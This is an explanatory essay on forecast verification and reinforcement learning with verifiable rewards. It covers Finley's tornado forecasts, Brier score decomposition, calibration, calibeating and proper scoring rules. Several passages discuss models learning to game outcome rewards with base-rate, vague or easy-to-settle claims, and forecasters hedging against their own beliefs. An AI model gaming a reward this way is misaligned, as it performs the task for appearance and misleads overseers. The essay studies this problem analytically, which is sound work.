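# Rewarding informative rather than trivially safe answers when training on verifiable outcomes

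## How can an answer be right and still tell us nothing?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model answers a question, a program compares the answer with what is known or later turns out to be true, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. The method relies on high-scoring answers being good ones. But a forecaster can also score well by saying little beyond what everyone already knew, and a model might learn to do the same. Meteorologists have worked on this problem since 1884 under the name of forecast verification, and they developed most of the tools for analysing it.

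### Finley's tornadoes

From March to May 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the U.S. Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes twice a day for eighteen districts of the central and eastern United States. He marked each district as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. That July he reported that more than 95% of his forecasts had come true. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the episode, pools the results into one table of 2,803 forecasts. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and one occurred 28 times. He forecast no tornado 2,703 times and was wrong 23 times. In total, 2,708 forecasts, or 96.6%, were correct. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives the same four counts.

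Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the U.S. Geological Survey, replied in the same journal two months later. Tornadoes had occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, so always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. Gilbert pointed out that one could beat Finley this way "without any study of the meteorological record", in a part of the reply reprinted by Halbert (2021) in *Library Series*. He thought the fallacy was to treat forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult.

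Gilbert also called Finley's results encouraging, and the counts support that view. A tornado struck in 1.8% of all cases, but in 28% of the cases where Finley had warned of one and 0.9% of the cases where he had not. A farmer who heard a warning had reason to think a tornado was about fifteen times more likely than usual. A neighbour who said "no tornado" every day would have told the farmer nothing, yet would have made only 51 errors to Finley's 95.

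Several people then proposed measures that give no credit for this kind of success. Gilbert subtracted the hits expected by luck, since 100 warnings scattered at random over the 2,803 cases would have caught about two tornadoes. On his scale, where 1 is perfect, Finley scored 0.216. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had caught (55%) and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he had raised a false alarm (just under 3%), which gave 0.523. Finley's two scores differ widely, but forecasting "no tornado" every time scores exactly zero on both measures.

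### Training on outcomes

A verifiable reward is a training reward computed by checking an answer against a known or later observed outcome. In the simplest version, a model solves a mathematics problem and receives 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes training of this kind as a common way to adapt language models to tasks with checkable answers. The model produces many answers without being shown how to earn the reward, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the higher-scoring ones more probable. Training therefore strengthens any habit that raises the average reward, whether or not the designers intended it. A flaw like the one in Finley's percentages matters more in training than it did in a journal, because the journal's readers could recognize that the number was misleading, while the training procedure uses only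 the number.

Researchers have applied the same method to events that have yet to happen. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model estimates the probability of a future event, and its reward depends on how close that estimate was to the outcome. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post with the forecasting company Mantic, examines whether such training can also improve frontier forecasting systems. Its model describes several scenarios that could lead to the event and gives each a weight, and this mixture determines the probability that the event happens before a given date. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) covers questions that already have a known answer. The model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer, and the reward combines a term for correctness with a term for how well the confidence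 matched the result.

### Scoring a probability

Finley could only forecast yes or no. A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and judging a set of these forecasts requires a few terms that meteorologists have long used.

The base rate is the share of cases in which an event happens. For Finley's tornadoes, it was 51 in 2,803, or about 0.018. A climatology forecast always gives the historical base rate, such as 0.018 for every district on every day. Because it uses no information about the current weather, it is the standard baseline in weather forecasting.

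The usual score for probabilities comes from Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A forecast of 0.8 for rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original figures are twice those given here.) The actual forecasts scored 0.095. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21, and forecasting "no rain" with certainty every time would have scored 0.30. But nobody knows beforehand that it will rain on three occasions in ten. If the historical records had suggested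 0.2, forecasting that rate every time (climatology) would have scored 0.22, and a forecaster who saw only that the period would be wetter than usual would have scored slightly better.

Brier proposed the score because he worried about forecasters' incentives. He wrote that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather, and he called forecasting for the score "playing the system". A proper scoring rule removes that temptation for probability forecasts, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.3, and 0.25 for reporting either 0.1 or 0.5.

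Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, give the standard illustration: if a perfectly calibrated forecaster assigns 0.7 to many events, about 30% of them fail to happen. Calibration is a property of the whole set, and one outcome cannot confirm or refute it. It is also easy to have without knowing anything in particular. Where it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster who says 0.3 every day is perfectly calibrated and never separates a wet day from a dry one. (The Brier score splits into terms that measure these two qualities separately.)

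Raw Brier scores are hard to compare, because some events are easier to forecast than others. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide kept by an international working group of meteorologists, warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score with no real skill. Hence the skill score, which is the proportional improvement over a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − BS/BS_ref

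A skill score compares a forecaster's error with that of a reference forecast, often climatology. A score of 0 means the forecaster did no better than the reference, 1 means the forecasts were perfect, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse. Brier's ten forecasts, measured against a constant forecast of 0.3, have a skill of 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55.

Finley's table shows why the reference forecast matters. A constant forecast of 0.018 has a Brier score of about 0.018, which looks close to perfect but reflects only the rarity of tornadoes. Finley's own forecasts, read as probabilities of 1 and 0, score 0.034, and their skill against climatology is about −0.9. If each "tornado" is replaced by 0.28 and each "no tornado" by 0.0085, the frequencies that actually followed those two forecasts, the score falls to 0.0153 and the skill rises to 0.14. This overstates Finley's skill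 somewhat, since nobody knew those frequencies until the season was over. But his sorting of the districts is the same in both calculations, and only the confidence has changed. His forecasts contained real information about tornadoes, but they scored worse than the constant forecast because he expressed them as certainties.

### The worry about safe answers

A safe answer is one that is likely to score well because it says little beyond what was already known. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) propose training models on claims that reality later settles. They set out to test a "standing objection" to rewards of this kind, which is that systems trained on them learn to make safe, vague claims because "probabilities near base rate are never badly wrong". Xu and colleagues raise a similar concern more cautiously, saying that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage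 a model to fall back on base rates under some training setups.

Whether a constant forecast is "never badly wrong" depends on how common the event is. Where it rains on 30% of days, a constant forecast of 0.3 has a squared error of at most 0.49 on any one day, while a bold forecast of 0.9 can have one of 0.81. But for Finley's tornadoes, a constant forecast of 0.018 has a squared error of 0.96 on a day when a tornado comes. Such days are so rare that the average error is still tiny, and the objection depends only on the average.

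A forecast near the base rate can also be given without gaming the score. In *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, Wilson and Ebert distinguish two meanings of "hedging". In everyday speech it means avoiding a definite commitment, and a forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities hedges in that sense, giving up the best possible score to avoid the worst. In 1967 the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein used the word more narrowly, for a forecast that differs from what the forecaster believes, such as announcing 20% while believing 50% because the score favours 20%. A model that outputs 0.3 because it has no evidence for a different probability hedges only in the everyday sense, since its forecast reflects what it knows. If a model has evidence for 0.8 and outputs 0.3, something has gone wrong in either the reward or the training. We can't tell these two models apart from their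 answers to a single question.

The objection also fails to distinguish between several kinds of behaviour, such as giving a probability close to the base rate and making a vague claim. A model can do either only if the task allows it, so it helps to sort tasks by what the model is free to choose.

In some tasks the question is fixed and the model must give a probability, so the only way to play safe is to give the base rate. If 40% of the questions in a training set resolve to "yes", a model could answer 0.4 to every one without reading them. Henry Helm Clayton, a meteorologist who took up the subject after Finley, set the standard for this case in 1889. As Murphy recounts, Clayton held that forecasts become valuable only when they succeed more often than a person who states "well known, or easily ascertained climatic facts".

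Other tasks let the model choose what to claim, so it can pick something easy. JWGFVR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost sure to be right but of little use. A model can state that forecast at 99%, be perfectly calibrated and get a nearly perfect Brier score without being vague. In 1892 Henry Hazen, another participant in the debate over Finley's methods, refused to count such "certainties" as proper weather forecasts. Reddy M and Karmakar include a similar tactic among the possible attacks on their own scheme, where a system stakes only claims that are easy to settle.

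A model can still choose how much to say, or whether to answer at all. "Some rain in New England this week" will come true more often than "rain in Boston on Tuesday afternoon", but it is less help to someone planning a Tuesday picnic. Clayton also noticed that a more specific forecast is generally worth more and succeeds less often. Verifiers at the time marked every forecast simply right or wrong, however vague its wording. Declining to answer is the extreme case of vagueness. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models that may answer or abstain on logic puzzles and mathematics problems, and varies the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 10.

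Designers have to choose a reward for failing to answer, even when they don't mean to offer that as an option. The forecasting model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* sometimes failed to produce a readable probability. One rule gave such a failure −1, the worst possible reward. A softer rule, meant to keep training from collapsing, gave it −0.25, the same reward as a forecast of 0.5 receives whatever happens.

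Whether training on outcomes favours safe answers depends on whether the model can choose which claims to make, how to word them, or when not to answer. A report that such training made a model bolder or more timid is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these the model could choose.

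## How does the Brier score separate calibration from information?

Finley's overconfidence worsened his Brier score, even though he had sorted his districts usefully. In 1973 Allan Murphy published a formula that splits the score into three separate terms. They measure how well a forecaster distinguishes more likely events from less likely ones, how well the stated probabilities match what happens, and how unpredictable the events were.

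### Murphy's formula

Take all the events to which a forecaster gave the same probability Pₖ, and let fₖ be the share of them that happened. Each event that happened costs (1 − Pₖ)², and each one that did not costs Pₖ². The average cost in this group is

fₖ(1 − Pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)Pₖ² = (Pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ)

Multiplying out the left side and rearranging gives the right side. The squared gap (Pₖ − fₖ)² disappears if the forecaster says fₖ instead of Pₖ. The other term, fₖ(1 − fₖ), is the variance of the outcomes within the group. The forecaster can't remove it by choosing a different Pₖ, because every event in the group gets the same probability.

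The Brier score is the average of these costs over all groups, with each group counting in proportion to its size nₖ. Call the total number of events N and their overall base rate ō. Without any sorting, the variance of the outcomes would be ō(1 − ō). Sorting lowers the average variance within groups by exactly the amount that the group frequencies vary around ō, since total variance is the variance within groups plus the variance between them. Hence

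BS = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

or, in words, Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability has a confusing name, because it is a penalty: it is 0 when every stated probability matches the frequency that followed, and it grows as they part. Resolution is a credit for sorting, and it is 0 if the event is equally common in every group. Uncertainty depends only on the events. It is also the Brier score of a forecaster who says ō every time, so it can serve as the reference in the skill score. Putting the formula into 1 − BS/BS_ref gives

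skill over climatology = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A forecaster beats climatology exactly when resolution exceeds reliability. Finley's table has a resolution of 0.0025 and a reliability of 0.0186, so his overconfidence raised his Brier score about seven times as much as his knowledge of tornadoes lowered it.

### A worked example

Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. The uncertainty term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is also the Brier score of a forecaster who predicts 0.3 every time.

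A second forecaster says 0.6 on 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 0.1 on the other 60, of which 6 happen. Both forecasts match the observed frequencies, so reliability is 0. Resolution is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.036 + 0.024 = 0.06. The Brier score is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15, and the skill is 0.06/0.21, or 29%.

A third forecaster sorts the events into the same two groups but overstates the difference, forecasting 0.8 and 0. Resolution is still 0.06, because it depends on the groups and not on the forecasts assigned to them. Reliability is now 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.022, so the Brier score is 0.172 and the skill is 18%. This forecaster is badly calibrated but still scores better than the perfectly calibrated climatologist. The advantage disappears only with greater overconfidence. Forecasts of 1 and 0 for the same groups raise reliability to 0.07 and the Brier score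 to 0.22, slightly worse than climatology.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives the same terms without Murphy's algebra by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts: the forecasts as issued, the same forecasts with each number replaced by how often the event occurred when that number was forecast, and climatology. For the third forecaster, these score 0.172, 0.15 and 0.21. Reliability is how much the correction lowers the score (0.172 − 0.15 = 0.022), and resolution is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than climatology (0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06).

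Resolution therefore depends on the reference. If the 40 events came from a wet city and the 60 from a dry one, someone who knew only the two cities' rainfall records could achieve the full resolution of 0.06. Siegert considers the overall base rate a poor reference wherever the data have trends or seasons. In forecasts of European summer temperatures, evaluated with a score related to the Brier score, resolution fell by nearly half when a forecast based on the previous summer replaced climatology as the reference.

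### Refinement and sharpness

Some authors merge resolution and uncertainty into a single term, refinement, which is the average variance left within the groups. Then Brier score = reliability + refinement, and lower refinement is better. In the example, refinement is 0.15 for everyone who uses the two groups and 0.21 for the climatologist. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) give an example in which the weather alternates between rain and no rain. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a refinement score of 0 and the second 0.25. A third forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days is poorly calibrated but also has a refinement score of 0. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.0625, much better than the 0.25 of the one who always says 50%.

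Sharpness, which is easy to confuse with refinement, describes how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. For yes-or-no events, forecasts are sharper when their probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. One measure is the average of P(1 − P), which is lower for sharper forecasts. This average is 0.21 for the climatologist, 0.15 for the 0.6/0.1 forecaster, 0.064 for the 0.8/0 forecaster and 0 for the 1/0 forecaster. The 1/0 forecaster is the sharpest of the four but has the worst Brier score. Anyone can be sharp by exaggerating, so the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery proposed in 2007 that a forecaster should maximize sharpness subject to calibration.

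For a calibrated forecaster, every Pₖ equals fₖ, so the average of P(1 − P) equals the refinement score. It also equals the Brier score, because reliability is 0. The sharpest calibrated forecaster therefore has the best Brier score. But the rule cannot rank the climatologist against the 0.8/0 forecaster, because one of them is not calibrated. The Brier score ranks them by adding reliability and subtracting resolution with equal weight.

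### Expected calibration error and AUROC

Language model researchers often report calibration by itself, as the expected calibration error (ECE). *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train models to state their confidence, gives the usual definition. Forecasts are sorted into bins, and the ECE is the average absolute difference between each bin's average forecast and its observed frequency, weighted by bin size. It is close to the reliability term, but uses absolute differences instead of squared ones. The 0.8/0 forecaster has an ECE of 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14, while the climatologist's is 0.

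Finlay and colleagues warn that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help the user identify the wrong ones. Adjusting the bins doesn't fix this, because ECE compares each forecast only with the frequency in its own group, while the information lies in how the frequencies differ between groups. If the 0.6/0.1 forecaster instead says 0.3 for every event, ECE stays at 0 while the Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.21, so a reward based on ECE alone would not penalize the lost information.

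Finlay and colleagues therefore report ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC, which measures discrimination. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. The example has 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The 0.6/0.1 forecaster ranks 1,296 of them correctly and ties on 708, which gives an AUROC of (1,296 + 354)/2,100, or about 0.79. The climatologist ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

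AUROC has the opposite weakness because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. A forecaster who says 0.02 on the 40 events and 0.01 on the 60 also gets an AUROC of 0.79, although both forecasts are far too low and the Brier score is worse than climatology's.

| Forecast on the 40 / on the 60 | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
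| 0.6 / 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.150 | 29% | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 / 0 | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.172 | 18% | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.070 | 0.06 | 0.220 | −5% | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.139 | 0.06 | 0.289 | −38% | 0.29 | 0.79 |

Resolution and AUROC rise and fall together in the table, but they don't always. A forecaster who swapped the two forecasts, giving 0.1 for the 40 events and 0.6 for the 60, would keep a resolution of 0.06, because the outcome rates of the two groups would still differ by the same amount. AUROC would drop to 0.21, and the Brier score would be 0.40.

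### What binning does to the estimates

Murphy's formula groups events by their forecast probability, so it relies on forecasts being repeated. Forecasts rounded to tenths put many events in each group. But a model that outputs 0.3127 may never output that number again, and a group with one event has an observed frequency of exactly 0 or 1. If the climatologist adds a meaningless digit to each forecast so that no two are alike, the formula gives a resolution of 0.21, the highest possible, and a reliability of 0.21. The Brier score hardly changes, but these two terms no longer give a useful measure of information and calibration.

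The usual remedy is to group similar forecasts into bins, but the ECE then depends on the bin width. With a single bin for everything, the 0.8/0 forecaster has an average forecast of 0.32 against a frequency of 0.30. Its ECE is 0.02 instead of 0.14 because the overstatement on one group largely cancels the understatement on the other. With one event per bin, the perfectly calibrated 0.6/0.1 forecaster has an ECE of 0.30. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the bins and sample size are reported with it.

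When forecasts differ within a bin, the three classic terms may also fail to add up to the Brier score. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, shows that two more terms are needed. One adds the variance of the forecasts within each bin. The other subtracts twice their covariance with the outcomes, which is large if the higher forecasts in a bin came true more often. For the 0.8/0 forecaster in a single bin, the three classic terms add up to 0.2104, but the actual score is 0.172 because the forecasts contain information that the wide bin hides.

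Stephenson and colleagues used 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, against 0.25 for climatology. With few bins, the three classic terms overstated the score by up to 25%, and both reliability and resolution tended to grow as the bins became narrower. Stephenson and colleagues propose adding the two extra terms to resolution, which makes it much less sensitive to bin width. Siegert avoids bins by fitting a smooth correction to the forecasts, for example with logistic regression, and taking differences between scores. This method assigns what is left over to reliability, so it can divide the same score differently from Stephenson's. Comparisons based on the Brier score or AUROC do not have this problem, because neither needs bins.

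### Calibration without knowledge

To be calibrated, the climatologist needs to know only the base rate and that it will not change. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing either. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who picks the weather and may be trying to make the forecaster look bad.

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses this game. Nature can make it rain whenever the rule gives a probability of rain below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster has to randomize, so that Nature knows the odds of each forecast but not which one will come up.

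Foster and Vohra (2011) outline a proof in their review *Calibration*. It treats forecasting as a game over a fixed number of days, in which the forecaster chooses probabilities from a finite grid and the forecaster's loss is the calibration error. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomization, the forecaster could work out the true chance of rain each day, round it to the grid and be well calibrated over a long enough run. John von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem that moving second gives no advantage in a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain and both sides can randomize. So the forecaster must also have a randomized strategy that keeps the expected calibration error just as low without the announcement, whatever the weather turns out to be.

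That argument proves that a strategy exists but doesn't construct one. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple one. Suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 10% and tracks a surplus for each, meaning the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number it implied. If some forecast has a surplus of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has a surplus and the higher has a deficit, because 0% can't have a deficit and 100% can't have a surplus. The forecaster picks between these two at random, favouring the one with the smaller surplus or deficit.

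Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on 20 days, with rain on 8 of them instead of the expected 6, and 40% on another 20 days, with rain on 4 instead of 8. The imbalances are 2 and 4, so the forecaster next says 30% with probability 2/3 and 40% with probability 1/3. Rain would worsen the record at 30% and improve the record at 40%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the expected effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains. A slight variant of the method guarantees that, in the long run, the average gap between forecast and frequency is at most 0.05 for forecasts in multiples of 10%. The method uses only past forecasts and outcomes, and Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name for it.

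Foster and Hart add that it is therefore unsurprising that many public forecasters are well calibrated. In 2019, FiveThirtyEight reported that 9% of the 107,962 forecasts in its 10% bin had come true. Foster and Hart suggest only that such a record is easier to achieve than it looks, not that these forecasters consciously balance their past errors. A language model with fixed parameters that answers questions one at a time cannot use the procedure as it stands, because it has no running record to balance. But on a set of questions with a stable base rate, it doesn't need the procedure, because it can be calibrated by forecasting the base rate every time.

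A stricter test could check calibration separately on the days after rain, on even-numbered days, and so on, but Foster and Vohra report that a forecaster can pass any countable list of such checks without knowledge. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then some randomized strategy almost always passes it with no knowledge at all. However, that strategy may require far more computation than the test does, and a test that compares several forecasters can pick out one who knows the true probabilities, if there is one among them.

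The theorem also covers tests that use the Brier score to judge a forecaster in isolation. A score of 0.15 is excellent if perfect knowledge of the probabilities would have given 0.14 and poor if it would have given 0.02, but the tester does not know which. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate a single forecaster against an unknown truth. A skill score is such a comparison, so it can show only that a forecaster knew more than the reference forecast reflects.

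Calibration remains useful to people who act on forecasts. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains that it lets us predict how many events will occur, but not which ones. An insurer who pays the same amount for each of the 100 events needs only the total, and the climatologist's 0.3 predicts 30 payouts as well as any other forecast could. But a fire service that can visit only 40 houses needs to know which ones to visit. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose buyers had learned to order more than its uncalibrated sales forecasts suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced the old one, the buyers kept ordering extra, and the company lost money until they stopped.

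### Calibeating

A forecaster could become calibrated by adopting the hedging procedure, but only by discarding any real knowledge of the weather. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart ask whether a forecaster can become calibrated without that loss. This is easy in hindsight. Changing the third forecaster's 0.8 to 0.6 and 0 to 0.1 keeps the groups the same and lowers the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.15. This reduction of 0.022 equals the reliability term. Foster and Hart use "calibeating" to mean beating a forecaster by that forecaster's own calibration error.

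Nobody knows the frequencies until the end, so their solution replaces today's forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster said the same thing. If it has rained on 40% of the days when the forecaster said 70%, then the next "70%" becomes 40%. This works for any sequence of weather and forecasts, even if the frequencies drift. The running average differs from the final one, but each new day moves it less than the last, so the error from using it adds less to the score over time. For a forecaster who uses m different numbers, the corrected Brier score after t days exceeds the original refinement score by at most m(ln t + 1)/t. With two numbers and 1,000 days, that is 0.016. If the third forecaster kept up the same pattern for that long, the correction would be certain to improve the Brier score, because it removes a calibration error of 0.022, which is larger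 than 0.016.

The method uses the original forecasts only as labels for groups of days, so "red day" and "blue day" would work as well as 0.8 and 0. It also adds no information. If a forecaster says 0.3 every day, there is only one group, and the method can only replace 0.3 with a better estimate of the base rate. A language model can achieve low refinement only through what it learns about the questions.

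The corrected forecasts are not always calibrated. Foster and Hart solve this by running the hedging procedure separately within each of the original forecaster's groups. The resulting forecasts are calibrated, apart from a small rounding error, and their long-run Brier score is at least as good as the original refinement score.

The Brier score uses squared error, but other proper scoring rules have their own versions of reliability and refinement. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that forecasts calibrated under the Brier score are calibrated under every bounded proper score. Calibeating under one score does not guarantee calibeating under another, because different scores can rank the same two calibrated forecasters differently on informativeness.

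Suppose half of all events happen. Ann forecasts 80% for half of the events and 20% for the rest. Ben forecasts 100% for 18% of the events, 0% for another 18%, and 50% for the remaining 64%. If both are perfectly calibrated, both have a Brier score of 0.16. Someone who has to guess yes or no every time will be right 80% of the time with Ann's forecasts and 68% with Ben's. Someone who acts only when nearly certain can use Ben's forecasts but not Ann's. Each of these decisions corresponds to a different proper score, so any single measure of information assumes something about how people will use the forecasts.

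Hedging within each of the original forecaster's groups avoids the disagreement. Foster and Hart prove that this stronger form of calibeating holds for every bounded proper score at once. Anyone facing a decision with bounded stakes therefore loses essentially nothing in the long run by using the new forecasts and ignoring the old ones.

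## If the question is fixed, does a proper scoring rule already reward information?

When the question is fixed and a model must give a probability, its only safe answer is the base rate. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a model with any relevant evidence gets a better expected score by using that evidence than by giving the base rate. The rule therefore rewards information, although the reward is very small for rare events.

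### What information earns

Call the base rate π, and suppose a forecaster's evidence about one event supports a probability of q. By the algebra behind Murphy's formula, reporting q instead of π lowers the expected Brier score by (q − π)². If the forecaster's probabilities are correct given the evidence, they average out to the base rate over many events. The average saving is then their variance:

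expected gain over the base rate = E[(q − π)²] = Var(q)

This is Murphy's resolution term, which was 0.06 for the 0.6/0.1 forecaster. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which half of all events have a 90% chance of happening and the other half have 10%. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, which is 0.16 worse than the 0.09 an informed forecaster would score.

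The other common proper score is the logarithmic or log score, which charges −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Reporting π when the evidence supports q then costs an extra

q ln(q/π) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − π))

The average of this quantity over all events is the mutual information between the evidence and the outcome, or how much the evidence reduces uncertainty about the outcome. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example, it is 0.37, out of the 0.69 that a forecaster with perfect foresight would gain.

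Under any strictly proper score, extra evidence improves an ideal forecaster's expected score unless it never changes the forecast. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove this in *The role of the information set for forecasting*. The forecaster could ignore the evidence and give the same answer as before, but when the evidence changes the forecast, honestly reporting the new one scores better in expectation.

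Comparing two forecasters is harder. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) counts one forecaster as better informed if adding random noise to their forecasts could reproduce the statistical behaviour of the other's. The better-informed forecaster has at least as much resolution under every proper score. When neither set of forecasts could reproduce the other in this way, as with Ann and Ben in the previous section, the ranking may depend on the score.

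Suppose an event has a base rate of 0.3, but a model has evidence that the probability in this case is 0.6. Answering 0.6 might look riskier than answering 0.3, but it improves the expected Brier score by 0.09 (lower is better). If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.36 instead of 0.09. If it does happen, which is more likely, the score is 0.16 instead of 0.49.

Only a forecaster who dislikes variation in the score has a reason to understate its confidence. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and whose pay depends on the squared error. An honest report earns 93.75 or 43.75, for an average of 81.25, while a report of 50% guarantees 75. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the guaranteed 75. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so it gives a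 model no such reason to understate its confidence.

### Subtracting a reference score

A designer who wants to reward only what a model adds to the base rate might subtract the base rate's score from the model's. Write S(p, y) = −(p − y)² for the Brier score as a reward, with higher values better. The new reward is

S(p, y) − S(π, y)

The second term does not contain p. Whatever happens, two answers to the same question differ in reward by exactly as much as before, so the best answer stays the same and every worse answer loses by the same margin. This is also true if the reference is a crowd forecast or a market price that differs from question to question, provided the model cannot influence it. The subtraction only moves the zero point, so that a positive average reward indicates skill. (Dividing by a reference score can change the incentives.)

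In group-relative training, the subtraction doesn't even move the zero point. The procedure samples G answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. The difference is the centred advantage:

Aᵢ = S(pᵢ, y) − (1/G) Σⱼ S(pⱼ, y)

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* to train a language model on news events, with eight answers per question. Since all eight answers share the same question and outcome, a reference score shifts each reward and their mean by the same amount, so it cancels.

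Suppose a group contains the answers 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the evidence supports 0.6.

| Answer | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.215 | +0.185 | −0.055 |
| 0.4 | −0.085 | +0.115 | −0.005 |
| 0.6 | +0.115 | −0.085 | +0.035 |
| 0.7 | +0.185 | −0.215 | +0.025 |

Subtracting the score of a constant 0.3 forecast would add 0.49 to every reward if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't, but it would not change any number in the table. A model learns little from a single question because either outcome in the table favours one of the two most extreme answers in the group, and 0.6 does best only on average over many similar questions.

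Centring shrinks each answer's expected advantage to (G − 1)/G of its true value, because the answer's own reward is part of the mean it is compared with. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) derives this for yes-or-no outcomes, and *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to questions with several possible outcomes. With eight answers, the factor is 7/8 for all of them, so the model learns slightly more slowly but in the same direction. The original version of group-relative training also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can change the probability that training favours.

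Group-relative training has a more serious limit when all the answers in a group are the same. If all eight answers are 0.3, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training, with or without a reference score. A proper score rewards an informed answer more than the base rate, but group-relative training can reinforce that answer only if the model sometimes produces it.

### Small rewards for rare events

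Evidence can improve the expected Brier score by at most Murphy's uncertainty term, π(1 − π), which is the improvement perfect foresight would give. For the log score, the limit is the entropy of the base rate, −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π).

| Base rate | Most that information can earn, Brier score | Most that information can earn, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.611 |
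| 10% | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0079 |

When the base rate drops from 50% to 1%, the limit falls by a factor of 25 for the Brier score and 12 for the log score.

Real evidence improves the score by less than this. Finley's tornado forecasts, even when corrected for overconfidence, gain only 0.0025 Brier points per forecast over climatology, about a seventh of the maximum possible gain of 0.0179. Under the log score they gain 0.0225, about a quarter of the maximum.

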